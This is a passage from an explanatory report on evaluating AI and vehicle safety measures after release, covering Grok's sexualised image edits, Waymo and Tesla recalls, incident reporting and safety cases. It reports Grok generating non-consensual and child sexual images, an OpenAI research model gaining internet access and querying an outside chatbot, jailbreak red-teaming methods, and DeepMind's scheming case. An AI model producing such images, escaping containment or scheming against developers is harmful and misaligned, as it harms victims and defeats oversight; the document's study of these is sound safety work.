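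### Measures that change who is counted

OpenAI's protections for teenagers include parental controls and age prediction, which uses an account's activity to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a related setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about subjects such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. The setting does not let parents read the conversations.

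Age prediction makes before-and-after counts unreliable because it changes the denominator, the number of accounts classified as teenage. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the teenagers but misclassifies 5% of the adults as teenagers. The protected group then consists of 9 million teenagers and 4.5 million adults, so a third of it is there by mistake. The remaining million teenagers keep the adult version, and the provider counts anything harmful they see as adult use. Harm per "teenage account" could fall sharply even if nothing changed for those million teenagers. To measure the harm they encounter, the provider would have to check the ages of a random sample of all its users, including those classified as adults.

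Outsiders can do part of this work with test accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute did this when it compared ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its mode for teenagers. The study's denominator was a set of prompts that the testers wrote, so it measured the product's behaviour rather than what happens to teenagers.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, chose a much stronger measure. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. Such a ban reduces the company's count of these chats by known minors to almost zero by definition, whether the teenagers find something better to do, give a false age or move to another chatbot. An evaluation of harm would have to start before the ban, to get a baseline, and follow the same teenagers for several months, asking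 about their sleep, their loneliness and all the chatbots they use.

### Grok's image editing

Outsiders could observe Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, more easily because it replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Over the next nine days Grok produced more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

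The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of Grok's images with the help of AI. It classed 65% as sexualised and 101 images, or 0.5%, as sexualised and probably showing children. The Decoder reports that the group estimated about 3 million sexualised images among all 4.6 million, including some 23,000 of children. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the images of children, and mistakes by the AI could widen that range.

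xAI first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported on 9 January, and X announced further limits soon afterwards. The public account later stopped producing the same flood of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. That is probably a real benefit, since a public post humiliates its victim in front of strangers. But X imposed the limits close to the peak of a craze, and crazes fade by themselves. With so few days of data before the limits, and most of those days in the middle of the surge, an evaluator has no sensible trend to extend.

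Charging for access also changes who uses the tool. In an invented example, free users and subscribers together make a million images a week, 30% of them abusive. After the provider limits access to subscribers, they make 100,000 a week, 50% of them abusive. The number of abusive images falls from 300,000 to 50,000, but the rate rises. Victims are better off, but the remaining users are more likely to misuse the tool, so the provider needs both figures to decide what to do next.

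Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested the chatbot after the new limits by asking it to alter photographs, often explaining that the person had not consented. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. Without the same test from before the limits, we cannot tell how much they achieved, but Grok still produced sexualised images for most prompts. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, so better protection was possible.

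A think tank's analysis from mid-January is consistent with this evidence. Most of the Grok content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity despite the new safeguards, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). Some of that content may have shown consenting or imaginary adults, so this share does not measure the rate of abuse.

Taking down existing images is a separate measure, which outsiders could check by opening the links. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample of 20,000 were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Anyone with the direct URL of a removed image could still open it.

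The largest later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), examined about 50,000 image conversations on X. It found that about 3% produced a non-consensual intimate image and that the problem persisted throughout the study period. This 3% cannot be compared with the 65% from January to measure a decline. The two studies would have given very different figures even for the same week, because the January figure is a share of images and includes every sexualised image, while the later one is a share of conversations and includes only intimate images made without consent.

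*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* is more useful for designing the next measure. It found that only 42% of the abusive requests were to remove clothing or increase nudity. Others were for a costume, a different pose or more transparent fabric, often through a series of small edits. A filter that recognised only requests to undress someone would miss more than half of the abusive requests.

### When users move elsewhere

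A measure can reduce harm from one product and increase harm from another. The European Medicines Agency lists several unintended changes in how people use medicines, and three of them have close AI counterparts.

| Change | With a medicine | With an AI system | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Patients move to a drug that is less safe for them | Users move to a product with weaker safeguards | Ask people who left, as well as those who stayed, what they use now |
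| Spill-over | Doctors withhold the drug from patients whom the warning did not concern | Adults get the version for teenagers, or nurses get refusals | Measure over-refusal among people with legitimate needs |
| Non-use | Patients take nothing, though a suitable alternative exists | People in distress stop asking anyone for help | Ask whether they found help elsewhere |

The Agency recommends that studies of such changes also include people the measure was not aimed at. Studies of AI systems should include former users too. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot in a way that harms 1% of them each month. A new measure halves the risk for those who stay, but 20% leave for a chatbot where the risk is 2%. The original provider now sees 40 harms a month instead of 100 and reports a fall of 60%. But another 40 people are harmed on the other chatbot, so the total has fallen by only 20%. If a third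 of the users had left, the total would not have fallen.

Researchers can study switching between drugs because health records follow the patient. Abtahi and colleagues found no significant increase in switches from valproate to other medicines after 2018. Overall sales are much weaker evidence of switching. Bellas, Català and colleagues (2025), in *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines*, found that fewer women used valproate while more used pregabalin. In the UK, switching from valproate could explain less than a third of the rise in pregabalin use. That rise was from 0.5% to 1.5% of women, or 10 in every 1,000, whereas no more than 3.2 in every 1,000 had been taking valproate in any month. The same check works for chatbots, because a safety measure can explain a competitor's growth only up to the number of people who left the original product.

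Complaints are also weak evidence that users switch services, since people who complain may stay and others may leave without complaining. When OpenAI began routing users' emotional messages to a different model in September 2025, the head of ChatGPT acknowledged strong reactions from users, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. The surge in Grok's images does not establish switching either. It began when Musk publicised the feature, and publicity is the simpler explanation, although rivals' refusals also gave people a reason to choose Grok.

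Models that anyone can download are the hardest alternative to monitor, because people can run them privately and remove their safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A provider that restricts a new ability may therefore delay misuse by only a few months, unless the developers of downloadable models remove that ability themselves.

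The three-month gap shows that people have an alternative, but not whether they use it. It is based on general benchmarks and may be wider or narrower for a particular kind of misuse. It also matters less for some harms than for others. Someone who wants to undress a classmate in a photograph only needs a model that complies, even if it isn't the best one. A teenager in distress is unlikely to install a model and more likely to open another app. Criminals with technical skills have the motive and the means to run their own model, so the people it is most important for a misuse safeguard to stop are probably also the most likely to switch.

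None of the evaluations of ChatGPT and Grok described here followed users from one product to another. A provider could begin to fill this gap by introducing a measure in different regions on different dates. If visits to less protected services rose in each region shortly after the measure was introduced there, the pattern would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The provider would need traffic data from an independent panel, since its own logs end when the user leaves. Data on website visits would still omit the use of models that people run on their own computers.

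## Incident reports and regulators' investigations

An evaluator without a control group or weekly figures may still have reports from people who saw something go wrong. These reports cost little to collect and can describe failures that nobody thought to test for, but counting them is a poor way to find out whether a measure works.

### Why report counts mislead

The European Medicines Agency lists four problems with using reports of suspected drug reactions to evaluate risk minimisation measures. People report only some of the reactions that occur. They report more when a measure, or news coverage of it, has alerted them to the risk. They report less once a reaction is well known, a pattern called the Weber effect. Regulators also often lack precise figures on how many people took the drug, so they cannot calculate a rate from the reports.

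Changes in the share of harms that people report can reverse the apparent result, as these invented figures show.

| Period | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the measure | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year after, when people are alert to the risk | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Three years later, when the harm is old news | 180 | 5% | 9 |

In the year after the measure is introduced, the number of reports rises by half although harm falls by a quarter. Later, reports fall by 70% although harm rises by a fifth. A company that judged the measure by the number of reports would therefore abandon it while it was working and later trust it as it became less effective. If the number of users also doubled in that first year, harm per user fell by more than 60%, which the reports would not show either.

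An evaluator can sometimes estimate the share of harms that users report by comparing two separate lists. Suppose users report 30 harms, hospitals find 50, and six are on both lists. Users then reported 12% of the harms that hospitals found, which suggests a total of about 250 harms. This estimate is too low if harms on one list are more likely to be on the other, for instance because hospitals encourage their patients to report.

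The Agency does not accept a comparison of report trends between a drug and its alternatives as adequate proof that a measure works. The same caution makes sense for chatbots, because the most famous one will attract the most complaints regardless of its safeguards.

Reports are stronger evidence when they show a grave harm continuing after a measure that should have stopped it. If a programme is meant to prevent pregnancies during treatment with a dangerous drug, each affected birth is a case it failed to prevent. The Agency treats continued reports of such harm as support for studies that suggest a measure is failing. The reports can also disprove a claim that a harm can no longer happen.

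### Who has to report what

Several laws and codes oblige companies to report serious incidents.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice | Companies that sign the Code, to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
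| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Much the same harms, without a separate category for cybersecurity | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread breaches of rights, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
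| US Standing General Order on crashes | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, to the federal road safety regulator | Certain crashes with the system in use at impact or in the 30 seconds before | Days for the gravest crashes, longer for some others |

The deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its product badly will report fewer incidents without missing a deadline. Companies will probably file few reports under Article 73 before the main rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

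The thresholds also leave gaps. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would normally fall outside that definition, though it could come under the Code. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the decisions California still has to make. It also urges the state to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

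Regulators may have to request information beyond what they are given. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The last question matters most for evaluating measures, because a failure report is much more useful with a record of what the company did next.

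Late reports can distort the data even where the duty to report is clear. In August 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had apparently filed late. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Some of the reports arrived in a single batch. Counting crashes by report date would have shown a false surge, so evaluators need to use the date of the crash.

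### Letting the public report, and adding the reports up

Companies file the reports described above, and most cover only grave events. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system for everyone else. It has three components:

- People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences that seemed wrong to them.
- An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
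- The administrator acts when the combined reports match a condition that calls for action.

The administrator of an incident reporting scheme can be the company that runs the AI system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A hospital, for example, might collect doctors' reports about software that writes up their appointments. Together, the reports might show a pattern that no single report would reveal, such as repeated errors with drugs that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its doctors and tell the developer.

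Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news events involving any AI system, so adding up their entries gives a rough count of stories by type and severity. Bug bounties deal with flaws one at a time.

The main example is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after users complained online. Word of the flattery spread quickly because it affected nearly everyone and made funny screenshots. Word of a fault that gave bad advice only to people with a rare disease would spread much less, and a dedicated system would be more likely than online complaints to catch it.

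Combining reports doesn't remove the problems of counting them. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a bank's loan applicants but 20% of those who report unfair treatment by its algorithm. The algorithm may be discriminating against the group, or its members may be more willing to complain. The bank knows how many people applied, so it can calculate reports per applicant and then examine the decisions themselves. The proposal is most useful for finding problems that deserve such a check. An administrator who used it to evaluate a measure would need to know that people's willingness to report had stayed about the same.

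### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Besides counting reports, NHTSA has investigated whether software remedies worked after release. One case concerns Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed, which the driver must supervise constantly. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) refers to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of all its US vehicles with Autopilot, about 2.03 million.

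The remedy was a software update with five parts, described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two, after which a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the speed control and feels the car slow down
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
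- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- on two models, larger warnings placed higher on the screen

Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate is an excellent process indicator, but it does not show whether drivers paid more attention.

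On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a "recall query", its procedure for checking whether a remedy is adequate. It knew of 20 crashes in vehicles that already had the update. In preliminary tests with the driver-facing camera covered, its engineers found that the update made no discernible difference to when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in vehicles already on the road, and drivers could change the setting even while driving. Tesla had also released other updates for related problems, such as skidding on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

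The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than the tests. Two million vehicles will have some crashes even with a good remedy, and the count alone cannot show whether there would have been 20 or 60 without it. The types of crash add a little evidence, because NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 467 earlier crashes into the same three types.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
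|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hits something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver accidentally overrides the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of the three crash types hardly changed. If the single-pull option had worked much better than the other parts of the remedy, accidental overrides should have made up a smaller share of crashes. The remedy may have had no effect, or it may have reduced all three types equally, but 20 crashes are too few to show a moderate difference in its effect on each type.

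NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the missing weekly mileage with Autopilot on and the remedy installed, with Autopilot on but no remedy, and with Autopilot off. It also asked how many vehicles had the single-pull option active, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the option would prevent. The agency could use these data to compare crash rates per mile. The comparison would still need care because Tesla can update nearly every car within weeks, and the few drivers without the update may be unusual.

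Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that the agency's letter showed the recall had done little to solve the problem. The test results and the optional setting give reason to doubt parts of the remedy, but they do not yet establish its effect on crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about that effect, more than two and a half years after opening the query.

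Closing an investigation may not settle whether a fix worked, because the decision also reflects how much harm the regulator has found. NHTSA ended an investigation of another Tesla function in 2026, after six software updates, because incidents were few and minor. But it stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed, as Electrek reported. In July it also closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

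### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove round it, near children who were getting off.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on this one media report. It explained in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the company's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely. The agency was in effect correcting for under-reporting, since it was unlikely that the only failure happened to be filmed.

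More incidents soon emerged in Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district told NHTSA of 19 incidents, five of which happened after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done this or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025).

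Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December over illegal passing of school buses. It had finished updating the software on all of them on 17 November. The company believed that the cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The incidents continued, and Austin had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). The cameras allow a rough comparison because they record violations whether or not anyone is watching for them. About 14 incidents occurred in roughly the first 11 weeks of the school year, before the update began, and nine more in about eight weeks of term afterwards. The rate fell from roughly 1.3 a week to 1.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also ignores any change in the number of Waymo cars on Austin's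 roads.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates accidents, describes one of the incidents after the update in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

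The software had stopped the car correctly and the human check introduced the error, so a further change to how the car detects buses might not have prevented this incident. Better training for the assistants, or a rule that the car stays stopped while it detects a stop arm, might have. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are a low standard here. But testing Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers would require the failure rates of both.

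On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Most of the violations it had identified occurred after Waymo said its remedy was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

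A fix can reduce the rate of incidents even if most of them happen after it, because the period after it may be much longer. If 12 incidents happened in the 12 weeks before a fix and 18 in the 30 weeks after it, 60% came after the fix but the weekly rate fell by 40%. But the remedy in this case was meant to keep the cars stationary, so many failures after it are good reason to ask whether it was adequate, even if the rate fell.

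In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA had already asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That count is a better denominator than miles, since a car can drive all night without encountering one. The agency also asked about the role of remote assistance, about a month before the incident in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

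According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the latest query is not a finding against Waymo, and the company says it has had no citations since March. At Austin's earlier pace, there would have been around 20 incidents in the weeks of term since then, so a true count of zero incidents would be strong evidence that something had improved, perhaps through a later change. But a citation is a penalty notice, and police may not issue one for every violation, so the bus cameras would be a better source.

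### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

In frontier AI, the company that had the failure often investigates it and decides when to resume work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the response that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. Its response also includes the 35-second halt system and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

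Removing live internet access is the change closest to safe design, and an auditor could check it directly. Continual testing is also sensible because a company that waits for accidents learns about weaknesses too late. However, the tests depend on the models' ability to find gaps and report them reliably. A new model might also take actions that earlier ones did not.

The pause stopped the risk from that work for eleven days, but it does not show whether the later changes reduced the risk. OpenAI had already tightened its research systems in August after an earlier incident, so the September event, like Waymo's later violations, followed a round of fixes. Before concluding that the August changes had failed, outsiders would need to know whether both events involved the same weakness and how many training runs and tests took place in each period. Only OpenAI has those counts.

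SB 53 might not have required a report of such an event. Its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or injury, although a model that deceived its developer could fall under another. Near misses are often the most useful incidents for improving a measure, because investigators can study the failure before anyone is harmed. If companies have to report only after an injury, they largely decide for themselves whether to disclose near misses.

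### What one investigated failure can prove

One confirmed failure disproves a claim that something cannot happen. If the number of encounters is known, one failure can also be strong evidence against a claimed failure rate. For example, if a company's fix really failed once in a million encounters, as the company claimed, the chance of a failure in the first 10,000 would be about 1%.

The same failure gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate. One failure in 10,000 encounters is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. A regulator needs the number of encounters to reject the company's figure, and even then could not tell whether the product is slightly or vastly worse than promised.

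A single case is better evidence about causes than about rates. In the Austin incident, investigators had video and the exact wording of the question and the assistant's answer, so they could see where the sequence of events went wrong. This doesn't show that wrong answers from assistants caused the other incidents, but NHTSA can find out by examining each one in the same way. If assistants had given wrong answers in 12 of 15 cases, the company would know what to fix first, even without a denominator for calculating a rate. The result could mislead if cameras or witnesses were more likely to pick up one kind of failure than another.

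A failure also cannot show that a measure is useless. A filter that blocks 99 of 100 dangerous requests has failed once, but removing it would let through the other 99. Repairing the cause of a failure doesn't prove that the measure works either, because the next failure may have a different cause. The company has to recreate the original situation to confirm the repair, and then divide the number of later failures by the number of times the situation arises.

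## Safety cases and the decision to keep, change or withdraw a measure

After confirming that a repair works, a company still has to decide whether the whole product is safe enough to stay on the market. Its evidence comes in different units that cannot be added together, such as hours of attack, survey scores, crash counts and shares of flagged messages. A safety case links this evidence to one conclusion, so readers can trace which result supports which part of the conclusion.

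Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot therefore doesn't cover the same model once it can make payments.

Every safety case has claims, evidence and arguments. A company might claim that novices cannot get weapons instructions from its chatbot. Its evidence might be that testers tried for 1,000 hours and failed. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the testers were more skilled than novices and faced the same filter as the public. If the company later loosens the filter, the test result is still accurate but no longer supports the claim, because the public no longer faces the filter that was tested.

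DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse risk. In an inability case, the company argues that the model could not give dangerous help even without safeguards. Once a model can give such help, the company needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards around the model.

### A published case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for an imaginary company. Its AI assistant could help a novice, someone with little expertise and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm. The company's main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

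- Helping novices along one named route is the only way the assistant could raise the risk that far.
- On that route, the risk stays below the threshold if the company keeps its safeguards and follows its policies.
- The company will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the effort goes into supporting the second claim. The safeguards are refusal training, filters on requests and replies, identity checks, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates that block newly found ones. The company also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

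To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route. Each member of a red team then tries to get the requests answered, and the company plots the number answered against the hours spent. The resulting curve for each tester contains more information than a pass or fail.

The company tests bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

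Clymer and colleagues also explain why the result should err on the safe side. The testers are more competent than novices, have at least the same resources, earn large sums for success and own no shares in the company. An auditor could check these claims against contracts and pay records.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

A safeguard that costs an attacker 60 days may or may not be enough, depending on how patient attackers are. Clymer and colleagues therefore put the test results into an "uplift model", which estimates the harm the assistant adds. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is

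R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time *t*. The company calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the uplift is the difference between the two.

The model represents safeguards as a delay. If an attacker needs *r* requests and makes *Q* a day, the work takes r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

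Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and everyone who finishes the work has the same small chance of success. Finishing takes 200 days without AI, 90 with a safeguarded assistant and 30 with an unprotected one. If 30 of the novices would persist for at least 30 days, five for at least 90 and one for at least 200, then one would finish without AI, five with the safeguarded assistant and 30 with the unprotected one. The safeguards reduce the number of finished attempts added by the assistant from 29 a year to four, which removes 86% of the added risk, even though every safeguard can be evaded.

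The 60-day delay comes from a test, but the number of people who would persist for 90 days comes from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### Static and dynamic cases

A static safety case describes a product on the day of release. Clymer and colleagues propose a dynamic one, in which the company recalculates the risk from new tests and monitoring data, so the conclusion can stop holding between releases. In their hypothetical example, the company tests before release and keeps testing afterwards. Its red team has months to search for jailbreaks and can also use those found on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

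Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to turn answers into harm. A month would be too slow for harms that take only days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

### A limit that monitoring can check

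A simpler invented case shows how a company can turn a limit on harm into a trigger. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a service. Of these, 5% get past the safeguard, account checks fail to stop 40% of those, and 0.1% of the remainder lead to severe harm:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.02 severe events a year

A rate of 0.02 events a year is one event every 50 years. If the company's risk acceptance criterion is 0.03 events a year, the safety case holds. It fails once more than 7.5% of attempts get past the safeguard, assuming the other figures stay the same. Staff can measure that percentage, but they cannot observe a change from 0.02 to 0.03 events a year.

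Live traffic logs do not identify successful attempts that the safeguard failed to recognise, so the company should not rely on them alone. It could also make 1,000 realistic test attempts each month and raise an alarm if 65 or more succeed. If the true success rate is 5%, chance would set off the alarm about once in four years. If it is 7.5%, the alarm would go off in about nine months out of ten.

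The safety case must also cover how quickly the company responds. If a universal jailbreak raised the pass rate to 100%, the risk would be 0.4 events a year, or 0.033 a month, so a single month would exceed the limit for the whole year. The company could still defend a one-month deadline if attackers need several months to cause harm, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, but it would need evidence for that delay.

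### How uncertainty carries through

The figure of 0.02 is only as reliable as the four estimates it is based on. The table gives each estimate an invented range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Factor | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1,000 | 500–2,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguard | 5% | 3.1–8% |
| Share of those not stopped by account checks | 40% | 32–50% |
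| Share of the remainder that lead to severe harm | 0.1% | 0.02–0.5% |
| **Severe events a year** | **0.02** | **0.003–0.12** |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.001 events a year, and multiplying the highest gives 0.4. The combined range in the last row is narrower because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by that much. This range is based on the assumption that the errors are independent and lognormally distributed, so a value twice the estimate is as likely as a value half of it.

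Under these assumptions, there is a 36% chance that the true risk exceeds 0.03. Multiplying the company's best estimates gives 0.02, but the average over all the possibilities is 0.037, because the high values pull it up. A company that claims expected harm is below 0.03 would therefore be wrong.

More than three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the share of attempts that lead to severe harm. If the company knew that share exactly, the combined range would narrow to between 0.008 and 0.048, whereas knowing the exact pass rate would hardly change it. Attack tests measure the pass rate but provide almost no information about the share of attempts that lead to severe harm.

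One solution is to use a cautious value for whatever the company cannot measure. If it assumes that 0.5% of the remaining attempts lead to severe harm, the highest acceptable pass rate falls from 7.5% to 1.5%. But using cautious values for every factor can make a tolerable product look dangerous, and Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

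The factors may also depend on one another, as layers of safeguards often do. If the account checks miss 40% of all attackers but 70% of those who get past the filter, the estimate rises to 0.035 and the safety case fails.

### What companies do now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI does not claim to have achieved full safety cases. It calls them an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

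OpenAI's release process already had some of the same parts. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Safeguards Reports, in which staff set out how strong the safeguards are and how they verified this. The Safety Advisory Group reads these reports together with a report on the model's capabilities and assesses the residual risk before making its recommendation.

The staged reviews that OpenAI described in November require a different argument at each stage. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on alignment, filters and monitoring, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*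 (2026). After release, investigators also look for misuse across several accounts. Reviewers assess both the model and the safeguards before each move, so good evidence for one stage is not automatically sufficient for the next.

In the incident behind OpenAI's September pause, 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that an agent was sending questions to an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped only after another two and a half hours. A safety case that relies on human intervention should assume that stopping an agent takes that whole period, unless drills show that staff now act faster.

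Under its 2025 approach, Google DeepMind justifies releases with the two kinds of case described above. Anthropic's 2025 framework required the company to specify its evidence in advance. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to giving outside evaluators a place inside it.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

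DeepMind has published an inability case for a different danger, scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. The company argued that its model lacked the stealth and awareness of its own situation needed to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of that case.

The reviewers focused on "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. DeepMind had itself identified several and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers disagreed. They held that nobody can accept the residual risk while a defeater remains unanswered. They also found no analysis of which claims mattered most or how confident the company needed to be in each.

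*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that DeepMind's tests only weakly confirmed its stronger claims, such as that the model lacked the stealth of a top human expert in situations relevant to real use. The paper also criticises the definitions of "stealth" and "basic situational awareness" as inadequate.

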